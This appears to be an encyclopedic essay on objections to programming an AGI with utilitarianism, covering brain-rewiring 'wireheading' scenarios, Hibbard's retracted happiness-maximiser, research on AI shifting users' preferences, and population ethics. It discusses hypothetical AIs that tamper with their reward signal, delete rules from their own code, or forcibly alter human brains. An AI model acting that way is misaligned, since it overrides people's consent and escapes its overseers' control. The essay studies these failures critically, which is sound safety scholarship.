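# Objections to building artificial general intelligence on utilitarianism

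## What the survey says about a utilitarian AGI

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including domains that are new to it. Its builders have to choose its aims, because a very capable system with badly chosen aims could do enormous damage even if its builders meant well. One option is to program the system with an ethical theory. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever brings about the most happiness, is an obvious candidate because it offers a single rule that looks like arithmetic.

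Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) considered building AGI on utilitarianism and rejected the idea in one paragraph of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, their survey of proposals for keeping AGI from harming humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, first issued the survey as a technical report in 2013. In a blog post of the same title announcing the report, Sotala described it as the first comprehensive survey of the field, with 82 pages and over 250 references. The journal *Physica Scripta* published a revised version online in December 2014 and included it in its 2015 volume. The newest work cited in the survey's paragraph on utilitarianism dates from 2012, so the verdict covers the literature up to about that year.

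### Programming a theory from the top down

The survey has three groups of proposals: things that society could do, such as regulating research; external constraints on an AGI, such as confining it to an isolated computer; and internal constraints, which are mostly ways of giving the AGI safe motivations. The section on utilitarianism, 5.2.4, is among the internal constraints. For this part of the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy use a distinction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, drew between technical failures, in which a system does not work the way its builders think it does, and philosophical failures, in which it works as planned but the plan was wrong. Their objection to utilitarianism concerns a philosophical failure, since it assumes that the programming succeeds.

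Sotala and Yampolskiy also use a division from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine ethics. In a top-down approach, designers build a system that implements a stated ethical theory. In a bottom-up approach, they start with no theory and try to evolve or simulate the mechanisms that produce moral decisions in people. A hybrid combines the two, and Wallach and Allen favour hybrids because they doubt that either pure approach is feasible. Sotala and Yampolskiy are very sceptical of pure bottom-up methods because a system can behave well in every test and then do something quite different in an untested situation.

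The survey rates most other top-down proposals little better than utilitarianism. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are too ambiguous to implement and, once made precise, contradict each other in many situations. Kant's categorical imperative, which says to act only on rules one could will everybody to follow, gets even less space than utilitarianism, and every author whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite on it finds it a problematic goal for an AGI. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel began with "maximize happiness", found it inadequate, and added growth and then choice. Value learning, in which the system infers what people value, is the only top-down proposal the survey rates well. Utilitarianism fails in the survey as an instance of a general problem, which is that people value many things and a short formula leaves most of them out.

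### The parts of the theory

"Classical utilitarianism" bundles together several claims that one can accept or reject separately. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, an essay of the 1990s by a computer scientist at Boston College, takes them apart in a way that suits a programmer. A robot that reasons from consequences needs a way to describe the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to score the result. Only the scoring is ethics, in Gips's view, however hard the predicting may be. The usual form of the score is

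$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ measures how well things go for person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets.

The first claim of classical utilitarianism is that consequences alone decide whether an act is right. The robot therefore considers only results, and a lie or a killing is never wrong in itself. The other claims concern the formula. Each $p_i$ stands for pleasure minus pain, which is hedonism about welfare. All the weights are equal, so nobody's pleasure counts for more because of who they are. The formula adds the scores, so a large enough gain for some people can outweigh any loss to others.

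Changing any one of these parts produces a different theory. An agent that gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 is an ethical egoist, which, as Gips remarks, makes the calculations easier but "doesn't make for a pleasant fellow". Raising the weights of people who are badly off at least partly answers the complaint that utilitarianism is unjust. If $p_i$ measures something other than pleasure, the theory is no longer hedonistic but is otherwise unchanged. An objection to a utilitarian AGI may therefore apply to only one of the parts.

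### One paragraph and a footnote

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy define classical utilitarianism as the theory that people should act for the most happiness and the least suffering. Taken literally, these are two goals that can conflict, so a program would need a single measure, the balance of pleasure over pain, which Gips gives. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite nine works on the prospects of AGIs that implement a utilitarian theory, and report a consensus that "pure classical utilitarianism is problematic and does not capture all human values". Their one example is an AGI that reprograms human brains to experience only maximal pleasure all the time, a prospect they call "unsatisfactory to many".

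Sotala and Yampolskiy claim only that the AGI *could* do this and that *many* people would find it unsatisfactory. Their objection is that utilitarianism leaves out things people value, not that it is false. A convinced utilitarian could agree and answer that people value some of the wrong things. But Sotala and Yampolskiy define a safe AGI as one that respects the basic values nearly all humans share, and in explaining those values they list forcible reprogramming of people's brains as one of two bad outcomes. By that definition, the AGI in the example is unsafe as soon as it does this to people who have not agreed.

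A footnote to the paragraph distinguishes utility functions from utilitarianism. A utility function is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent can choose between actions, while utilitarianism is one particular ethical system. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a utility function can also implement egoism, and possibly even virtue ethics or a theory based on rights. Gips's egoist, for example, has a utility function that counts only one person's welfare. The distinction matters because writers on AGI often discuss utility functions. An argument that any agent with a utility function will try to gather resources is not an argument against utilitarian agents in particular, and a defect in utilitarianism does not apply to every machine that maximises a utility function.

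The survey's paragraph on a utilitarian AGI omits several objections that people now associate with the idea. It does not mention tiling, in which the AGI fills all available matter with copies of whatever scores best. The closest example is in section 2.2, where an AGI that has most human values but lacks the value of novelty fills a solar system with minds that repeat a single satisfying experience. The paragraph also omits the difficulty of computing consequences, which section 5.2 lists among three problems that Wallach raised for top-down approaches in general. It does not cover population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist. Moral philosophers developed that field largely without machines in mind.

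### Nine works and a "consensus"

Nine works are weak evidence of a consensus, particularly as they come from only seven sets of authors. Colin Allen contributed to two of them, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson to another two. The oldest is "Ethical machines", a 1982 chapter by the statistician I. J. Good. Much of the rest belongs to machine ethics, a field that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe as mostly concerned with nearer-term uses of AI, and several of these authors were thinking of household robots.

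In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a design for a household robot "based on Utilitarianism" that would mop the floor, make tea, wipe the kitchen counter and monitor its owner's health. Wearable sensors would send it the owner's vital signs, and Bayesian networks, which model how likely one condition makes another, would estimate risks such as a stroke or a fall on the wet floor. Each outcome would have a utility from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs, with a high fever at perhaps −800, and a planner would choose the course of action with the highest expected utility. Cloos does not report a finished robot.

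The first Utilibot is hardly utilitarian in the classical sense. It scores blood pressure and heart rhythm, where Bentham would have scored pleasure, and it has only one user, so it has no other person's welfare to weigh equally or add to a total. Cloos defers pleasure and pain to version 2.0 and a second person to version 3.0. The design does have a utility function, but according to a footnote in the survey, that should not be mistaken for utilitarianism.

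Cloos does defend the theory, though. In another of the nine works, Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had objected in 2000 that no machine could calculate all the consequences of its actions for everyone and for all time. Cloos replies that this objection treats utilitarianism as a method for making decisions, whereas most utilitarians use it to say what makes an act right and leave an agent free to choose by some more practical procedure, such as estimating probabilities.

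The Andersons, with Chris Armen, went further than Cloos and wrote software. Their paper, subtitled *Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories*, is in the same 2005 symposium collection as the Utilibot, published by AAAI, the American association for AI research. They later moved away from utilitarianism, and the survey cites their 2006 article again, under value learning, as an example of systems built on several moral duties. In these systems, human experts judge conflicts between duties and the program is meant to generalise from their judgments. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons were cautious about any single-principle theory of right action, including utilitarianism, because none is "generally accepted".

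Gips's position is less clear. Gips writes that theories about consequences seem at first glance the most scientific and the easiest to put into a robot, but that there is "a tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict different people's pleasure on a scale that allows adding or even comparing. Rule-based theories seem to Gips to "offer more hope". But Gips also sees an advantage in a utilitarian robot. Few people could live all day by a theory that keeps asking them to justify such things as dinner in a restaurant while children starve, whereas a robot could. Gips then questions, in parentheses, whether anyone would like the consequences. Gips presents the essay as speculation meant to raise questions, so it is an odd source to cite for a settled view.

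The philosopher Christopher Grau rejects utilitarian robots, at least those that deal with people. The survey cites his 2006 article, which he later revised and expanded as *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (Grau 2009). Grau starts from the film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer takes control of humanity to save it, and asks what the computer has done wrong. One familiar complaint about utilitarianism is that it alienates people from themselves. A man who saves his wife from drowning after checking that the general welfare permits it has had, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Grau thinks this objection is powerful for humans but weak for robots, since a designer can leave out the attachments and personal projects that would conflict with impartial calculation.

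Another objection applies however the machine is designed, because it concerns the people affected by its actions. John Rawls held that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons because it lets gains to some people make up for suffering inflicted on others. Grau gives the example of a doctor who kills one lonely patient for organs that will save five. Killing the patient would be just as wrong if a robot did it, and Grau concludes that robots should not use utilitarianism in their treatment of humans, either as a method of deciding or as a standard of rightness. This rules out Cloos's solution, which was to keep the standard and change the method. Grau does allow utilitarianism between robots. Machines that can feel but have no individual identity might reasonably sacrifice one of their number for the rest, and a utilitarian code may be the best one for them.

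Grau firmly rejects a utilitarian machine, but on different grounds from the survey's. He objects to summing people's welfare, and his objection would remain even if the robot perfectly understood everything that makes a human life go well. An AGI that rewires brains for pleasure appears nowhere in Grau, Gips or Cloos. The closest example is in section 2.2 of the survey, where Sotala and Yampolskiy draw on a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm to argue that every moral theory so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine followed it. There, the machine maximises the satisfaction of preferences by giving people desires that are very easy to satisfy. Sotala and Yampolskiy also thank Muehlhauser for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process". The idea that utilitarianism fails because human values are too complex for it seems to be the view of one circle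 of AGI researchers more than a finding common to the nine works.

It would be safer to say that, apart from Cloos, the writers cited in the paragraph mostly either argue against building a machine on pure utilitarianism or prefer some other basis, for reasons as different as measurement, computation and individual rights. Even that does not cover work the paragraph leaves out. *Which consequentialism* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) notes that some researchers in machine ethics had proposed utilitarian or similar theories as organising principles for artificial agents. Its own concern is that such theories come in many versions, with "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict, so a programmer would first have to choose a version. The essay *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, written with knowledge of Muehlhauser and Helm's paper, reverses the argument from complexity,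 holding that the need to write ethics down formally is a good reason to discard many of the intuitions that stand in the way of a coherent system.

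## Rewiring people for pleasure

Sotala and Yampolskiy's one example against a utilitarian AGI is a machine that reprograms human brains for constant, maximal pleasure. Spelled out, the argument behind it has three premises:

1. A classical utilitarian AGI does whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
2. Altering people's brains produces more pleasure than improving their lives does.
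3. A world in which an AGI had altered everyone's brains in this way would be bad.

Therefore nobody should build an AGI on classical utilitarianism.

The argument concerns people who already exist. It assumes that the AGI can neither create nor kill anyone, because creating new minds raises separate problems. With the number of people fixed, total and average pleasure rise and fall together, so it does not matter which the AGI maximises.

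### Two kinds of wireheading

Writers on AI use "wireheading" for two different things. In the first, an agent takes control of its own reward signal. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, may get more reward by tampering with the signal than by doing its task. In the second, an agent correctly pursues human pleasure and produces it by acting directly on human brains. The argument is about this second case, in which the machine works as designed.

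In a footnote, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) distinguishes an AI rewiring people from an AI rewiring itself. It sets aside today's reinforcement learners and assumes a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. Such a machine would gain nothing by tampering with its own circuits, because that would leave human brains unchanged.

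Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that a reinforcement learner is in effect a hedonistic act utilitarian, since both choose each act by how much of some signal they expect from it. Roff therefore calls reward hacking, in which a program collects reward in a way its designer did not intend, "old wine in a new bottle", and compares the self-tampering kind with classic objections to utilitarianism. Bentham held that the game of pushpin was worth as much as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, and a maximiser likewise has no reason to reject an easy source of reward. Roff is not surprised that other researchers found learning agents would use a "delusion box" to alter their own inputs.

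Roff's comparison with the delusion box fits an egoist better than a utilitarian. A utilitarian has to count everybody's pleasure, as Roff also says, and would neglect everyone else by retreating into a private delusion box. Another of Roff's comparisons is closer to the rewiring case. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of the world can be indifferent to all the others, and Roff finds the same weakness in utilitarianism. An AGI that scores only pleasure is indifferent to everything else in a person's life.

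### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm use a thought experiment to explain how a well-meant goal could lead to rewiring people. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories did exactly as told, often with unintended results.

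They trace the danger to two of the genie's properties. "Superpower" means that it can reshape reality by methods no human would expect. "Literalness" means that it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

How the genie maximises pleasure depends on the definition of pleasure it is given. Muehlhauser and Helm consider one from neuroscience, on which pleasure is something the brain adds to a sensation rather than a sensation itself. One pattern of neural activity encodes the sensation, and regions called hedonic hotspots add further activity, a "pleasure gloss", that makes it pleasant. A machine with drugs, neurosurgery or nanotechnology could apply the maximum gloss to every sensation people have. They might then carry on with their lives and enjoy every minute, although it is hard to see how they would choose between things that all felt equally pleasant.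 Or, in Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, the machine could restructure people's brains so that a single, easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, gets the maximum gloss.

Giving the machine the goal of satisfying people's desires does not help if it may change those desires. People's desires are inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them, and one person's desires often conflict with another's. Rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground removes both obstacles. Muehlhauser and Helm think this would probably yield more satisfaction than building and maintaining a utopia for people as they are.

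The thought experiment assumes that engineers can build a machine's goals separately from its abilities, which could be questioned in practice, according to an essay published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. It also assumes that intelligent machines generally take requests literally, which is doubtful. But the objection to utilitarianism does not depend on this second assumption. A machine that rewires people after somebody asks it to "make us happy" has misunderstood the request. If its goal really is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, however, it has made no such mistake, and better common sense would not change its plans.

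### Hibbard's retraction

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a machine of roughly this kind and later withdrew the idea. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wanted intelligent machines to have unconditional love for all humans as their basic emotion. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were not. Hibbard saw a danger in maximising a single number such as average happiness, because it might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. A 2008 version replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction".

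In a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the AI would maximise its reinforcement "by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily. The AI maximises its own reward, but that reward depends on human happiness, so it can increase the reward by altering people. Changing the target from a happy face to a satisfying life made no difference, since a machine that can alter brains can alter how satisfied people are with their lives. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Hibbard's replacement proposal as building on value learning.

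### Whether the machine has to maximise

Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that forbidding an AGI to touch anyone's brain would stop it from doing so. If the rule is not part of the machine's goals, it is an obstacle to them, and the machine could delete the rule from its code or build another machine without it. If the rule is part of the goals, someone has to define its terms. For example, if the rule is "do not harm humans" and harm means pain, the machine could rewire people painlessly without breaking it.

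Roff is more hopeful about constraints and borrows J. L. Mackie's description of them as devices for countering "specific evils". Forced rewiring is one such evil that designers can foresee, so banning it might be worthwhile even if the ban did nothing about evils they had not foreseen.

A utilitarian might also try to derive the rules from the theory. Rule utilitarians follow the rules that do the most good when people generally observe them, even when breaking one would do more good. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, the guest essay on the website Reducing Suffering, gives a standard reply: if consequences are the test of a rule, the best rule is to do whatever has the best consequences, and the machine is back to maximising. In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Tännsjö (1998) defends the theory as a criterion of rightness, but thinks that utilitarians also need everyday moral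 rules because nobody can ever know that an action is right. Cloos defended the household robot in a similar way. An AGI that ran on such rules might never consider rewiring anyone. But on this view the rules make up for ignorance, and a machine that became confident enough about the results of rewiring would have no utilitarian reason to keep to them.

The goal could also be something less than maximum happiness. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a proposal to make an AGI easier to control by giving it goals that are easy to satisfy, so that it has little to gain from seizing more resources. An AGI whose only goal was to make everyone fairly happy would not have to maximize the pleasure in every brain. It might still rewire people if that were the easiest way to meet its goal.

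Some of these designs may be safer than a pure maximiser. But none makes classical utilitarianism a workable goal for an AGI, because a designer who adds a binding constraint or a stopping point has chosen not to implement the theory as it stands.

### Whether rewiring gives the most pleasure

Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody can predict exactly what a hedonistic machine would do. Rewiring has costs, including the fear and resistance of the people it happens to and the resources it uses up. Suppose that improving the world adds $g$ units of pleasure per person per year, that rewiring adds $r$ units after upkeep, and that rewiring has an additional one-off cost of $c$. Over $T$ years, rewiring wins if

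$$(r-g)\,T > c.$$

If $r$ is larger than $g$ at all, the gain outweighs any fixed loss over a long enough period. Upkeep could take considerable resources, because people who lie on the ground all day don't grow food or repair machines, but a very capable AGI could presumably do that work. The resources required therefore seem unlikely to prevent the rewiring in the long run, and whether it happens depends mostly on whether $r$ is larger than $g$.

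On the gloss theory, driving the brain's hotspots to their maximum would almost certainly give a person the most pleasure possible. Good food, friendship and success give pleasure only through these hotspots, so no improvement in the person's circumstances could give more.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, discuss Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is told "Make us happy" and implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. They point to a psychological measure of well-being with five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Electrodes would be unlikely to deliver all five. But a machine that pursued relationships and achievement for their own sake would no longer be hedonistic. If it scored the five elements by what people feel or report, it could raise the scores by altering the feelings and the reports,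 as in Hibbard's case. Aliman and Kester say that a better measure alone does not rule out perverse results.

### Whether the result would be bad

A convinced hedonist can accept the first two premises and deny that anything has gone wrong. Tännsjö accepts much harder conclusions than universal bliss. One of them, which Tännsjö calls "ultra repugnant", is that we may have to torture one person to make many already very happy people happier by an amount too small for them to notice. Tännsjö is writing about ethics in general, not AGI, but someone who accepts that conclusion should have little trouble accepting a world in which everyone feels as good as possible.

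Most people have trouble with the idea of rewiring people for pleasure, and Muehlhauser and Helm treat this reaction as evidence that people value more than pleasure. The inference goes back to Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an "experience machine" that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Most people say they would not plug in. Many philosophers have concluded that hedonism is false because people want contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences, but Tännsjö rejects this objection.

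Experiments have since cast doubt on the inference. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested an inverted version of the thought experiment, in which participants hear that their life so far has been a simulation and choose whether to unplug. People who cared mainly about reality should want to leave, but the results suggest that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have known, whether it is real or virtual. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, likewise attributes the refusal to plug in to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay the same. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk as a possible influence and notes that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

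Not everyone accepts this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* covers an "expertise objection", roughly that trained philosophers judge such cases better than survey participants do. The inverted case is also an imperfect test, because someone who unplugs may lose friends and family along with the simulation, and wanting to keep them is not a bias.

Even if the studies are right about Nozick's machine, their conclusions apply less well to the AGI. Nozick's machine offers a varied life that people choose for themselves, and they can decline it. The AGI would rewire people without asking and may give them only a single sensation. Someone with no attachment to the status quo could object to both differences. But rewiring all of humanity would be an enormous change, so status quo bias probably explains some of the horror people feel at the idea.

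A hedonist could also object that Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition of human values already rules out forced brain reprogramming, so their example was bound to count against utilitarianism. The example does beg the question as an argument that utilitarianism is false. It works better as an argument about safety, because a hedonist who thinks that nearly everybody is wrong about pleasure must still admit that the machine would override what nearly everybody wants. However, the definition rules out only forced reprogramming. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that they are agnostic about major changes to human values that are less obviously catastrophic, and an AGI that altered only volunteers might be such a case, though a powerful AGI might also be very good at getting people to volunteer.

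### Changing what people want

Preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, seems to avoid this objection. The essay on Reducing Suffering argues that the theory answers any objection that a machine would do something "nobody wants", because a machine that maximised the satisfaction of preferences would not do it. Such a machine would not rewire the brains of people who did not want it to.

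But Muehlhauser and Helm's machine also satisfies preferences, after it has rewritten them. The two sides disagree because they count preferences from different times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the difference precise. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's state of mind at step $t$, and let $R_{\theta_t}$ be the rating that the person in that state gives to what happens. A machine could maximise either of these sums:

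$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the machine's action. The left sum uses the person's opinion at each moment, while the right sum always uses their initial opinion.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. A machine that goes by Bob's current opinion scores −100 the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and +100 each time after that, so over more than two steps it does best by converting him. A machine that goes by his original opinion leaves him alone. But if Bob was a believer to begin with, that machine keeps showing him conspiracy theories forever, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compare eight possible objectives, including these two, and find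 that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so restrictive that the machine can often do nothing.

Recent papers raise this worry about language models. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction with AI, so developers should govern how those preferences change as well as satisfy them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

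Some experimental evidence suggests that talking to an AI changes what people want. In Shi, Fang and colleagues' *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whichever partner they had originally wanted. In a 28-day study of 981 people that the researchers ran with OpenAI, daily conversations also shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

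This is still very different from the machine Muehlhauser and Helm describe. The chatbots in the short experiments were told to be supportive, not to win people over, and participants who found the AI more supportive than they had expected may simply have learned something about it. Tailoring a model to its user may also matter less than expected. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. The study found that several changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation. Neither study shows a system changing people's preferences in order to satisfy them.

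### What people would want on reflection

Sotala and Yampolskiy's preferred answer is to have AGI aim at what people would want under better conditions. Many people have desires about their own desires. A drug addict, for example, may want the drug and also want not to want it. "Ideal preference" theories account for this by asking what people would want if they were fully informed and had thought it through. Yudkowsky's version for AGI, coherent extrapolated volition, is partly defined as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were.

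A machine that maximises satisfaction can raise its score by changing what people want. Aiming instead at what people would have wanted on reflection removes this incentive, because altering people doesn't change the goal. Value learning can work in a similar way. The machine starts with a range of utility functions that people might have, assigns each a probability, and treats human behaviour as evidence about which one is right. Altering people would then make the evidence less reliable without making any outcome better. But a badly designed learner might take the new behaviour of rewired people as evidence of what they had wanted all along.

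The sum that uses only Bob's original opinion freezes people's present opinions. Extrapolation also avoids this, and Muehlhauser and Helm count that as an advantage because it leaves room for moral progress.

Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that human desires change over time and are too inconsistent to fit a single utility function, and that several competing systems in the brain seem to produce them. They also admit that coherent extrapolated volition remains vague, while a program would need an exact definition. The extrapolation might take an enormous amount of computing, and the AGI would have to behave safely before it had worked out what people would want. Muehlhauser and Helm add that nobody has settled whose values the machine should extrapolate, or how far different people's values would converge.

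Extrapolating people's wishes does not rule out rewiring altogether, either. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a woman who wants cake but wishes she did not, and a machine that followed her considered wishes might well adjust her appetite. If Tännsjö is right that only pleasure has value in itself, people who knew more and thought longer might come to agree. The machine would then have their idealised consent to the outcome that Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted to avoid. Other methods of extrapolation might give the opposite result. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that several methods may be equally valid, with no objective grounds for preferring one, so whether the AGI rewired anybody could depend on which method its programmers happened to pick.

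## Filling the universe with happy minds

The argument about rewiring assumed that the AGI could neither create nor kill anyone. Without that assumption, a utilitarian AGI may have no use for people at all:

1. A classical utilitarian AGI brings about the greatest possible sum of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it.
2. The matter and energy that keep humans alive could support other minds that would feel far more pleasure in total.
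3. A world in which an AGI had replaced humanity with such minds would be bad.

Therefore nobody should build an AGI on classical utilitarianism. The first premise relies on the total view, on which a population is better the greater its total welfare. Some utilitarians combine people's welfare differently, so one could reply that the problem comes from adding it up and that a better formula would avoid it.

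### Ecstatic minds and drab ones

People often confuse two scenarios for what such an AGI would make. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a machine told to maximise pleasure would use all available resources to fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If the programmers had defined pleasure more loosely, as anything that works as a reward signal, the machine could make trillions of tiny minds that each raised its signal to the highest number it could. It is doubtful whether those minds would feel anything.

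The other picture comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called it the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". The total view implies this because enough small amounts add up to more than any fixed large one. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, quotes Parfit's comparison with milk, in which the most milk might be in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each.

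Everyone in Muehlhauser and Helm's universe is as happy as possible, while nobody in Parfit's population is more than slightly happy. A total utilitarian AGI could produce either. Suppose that a mind using $r$ units of resources has welfare $w(r)$. With $R$ units the AGI can make $R/r$ such minds, for a total of

$$\frac{R}{r}\,w(r)$$

so it chooses the kind of mind with the highest $w(r)/r$, the most welfare per unit. If intense pleasure is cheap, the universe fills with ecstatic minds. If a flicker of pleasure is cheap and each further increase costs more than the last, it fills with drab ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses much the same measure to define "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Nobody knows what hedonium would be like, and the smallest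 mind that can feel pleasure may not be able to feel very much of it.

In another of the survey's examples, countless minds repeat a single satisfying experience. Sotala and Yampolskiy take the example from Yudkowsky, who uses it to argue that value is fragile, so that leaving out one ingredient, in this case novelty, can spoil the result even when the rest are right. The outcome resembles the ecstatic universe, but the AGI in this example has most human values and is not a utilitarian. A hedonist would see nothing missing, because a pleasure that feels the same the millionth time is worth just as much.

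### A worked example

Suppose an AGI controls 1,000,000 units of resources and has three options. Option A leaves the resources with the 1,000 people who exist now. Options B and C spend everything on new minds, so the existing people die. The example leaves out everyone who died before the AGI chooses.

| Option | Who exists | Welfare each | Total | Average | Score with critical level 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
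| A | 1,000 existing people | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 50,000 |
| B | 1,000,000 new minds | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | −49,000,000 |
| C | 10,000 new minds | 200 | 2,000,000 | 200 | 1,500,000 |

The total view ranks C first, then B, then A. The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, which gives the order C, A, B. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each life before adding, so a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is good for the person living it. With a level of 50, the order is again C, A, B.

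Averaging and critical levels therefore block the drab population, but all three views choose the ecstatic one. Raising the critical level does not help much. With a level of $c$, C beats A as long as

$$10{,}000\,(200-c) > 1{,}000\,(100-c),$$

which holds for any $c$ below about 211. By then every option has a negative score, and the AGI would do best to leave the universe empty.

The average view blocks B only because the example ignores the dead. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. With so many people already counted, each option's effect on the average depends almost entirely on its total welfare. The average view then ranks the options C, B, A, as the total view does. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, mention this as one reason to doubt that average utilitarianism escapes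 Parfit's problem.

One can reject C by denying that the new minds are as well off as the table assumes. A mind that loops one pleasant moment has no friends and never learns anything, and someone who rejects hedonism might score its welfare at 5 instead of 200. Option C would then total 50,000, which is less than A. But a total utilitarian AGI with a richer account of welfare would look for whatever minds score best per unit on that account, and these are unlikely to be human. It might replace humanity with a civilisation of digital poets and scientists, which would be a much better outcome than hedonium but perhaps no better for the people replaced.

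### The claims of people who already exist

The other way to reject C is to give existing people a claim that merely possible minds lack. If only the people who exist now count, A is best, because they have 100 each in A and nothing in B or C.

Adding a happy person increases the world's total happiness, but it is not better for anyone. It does nothing for the people who already exist, and Bader argues that existence cannot be better for the new person than non-existence, because the two are not comparable for that person. A total utilitarian who favours the addition wants more happiness and treats people as replaceable containers for it. On a "person-affecting" view, happiness matters because it is good for somebody.

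Taken strictly, this leaves an AGI with too little guidance. If only existing people count, B and C are equally good, and so is a world in which the new minds are in constant agony. Bader does not defend that version. The one Bader finds free of objectionable values and doubtful metaphysics compares only outcomes with the same number of people, so it does not rank A, B and C.

### Why population ethics is unsettled

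One might hope that philosophers will eventually find a formula that gets all these cases right. Gustaf Arrhenius, a philosopher in Stockholm, has proved several theorems to the effect that no formula can. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest, which has four conditions:

- **Quality.** At least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
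- **Inequality aversion.** Take any group at a high level of welfare, and any middle and low levels. For some larger group at the low level, putting everyone in both groups at the middle level is at least as good.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

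Each of these conditions sounds modest, but they can't all be true. Suppose that the quality condition holds of 1,000 people at welfare 100, and that a million people are enough for inequality aversion. By dominance addition, raising the 1,000 people to 101 and adding 1,000,000 people at welfare 1 makes things no worse. By inequality aversion, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as that. By egalitarian dominance, raising everyone to 3 is better still. So 1,001,000 people at welfare 3 are better than 1,000 people at 100, which the quality condition rules out.

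The total view avoids the contradiction by violating the quality condition. The average view and the critical-level view both violate dominance addition, the average view because the first step lowers the average from 100 to about 1.1.

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) makes it harder to escape the problem by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, because its theorem does not depend on rejecting that conclusion. The theorem targets something close to what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the better population contains any number of terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living. The total view implies this too. For example, a thousand lives at −1,000 and 1,200,000 lives at 1 add up to 200,000, twice the total of option A.

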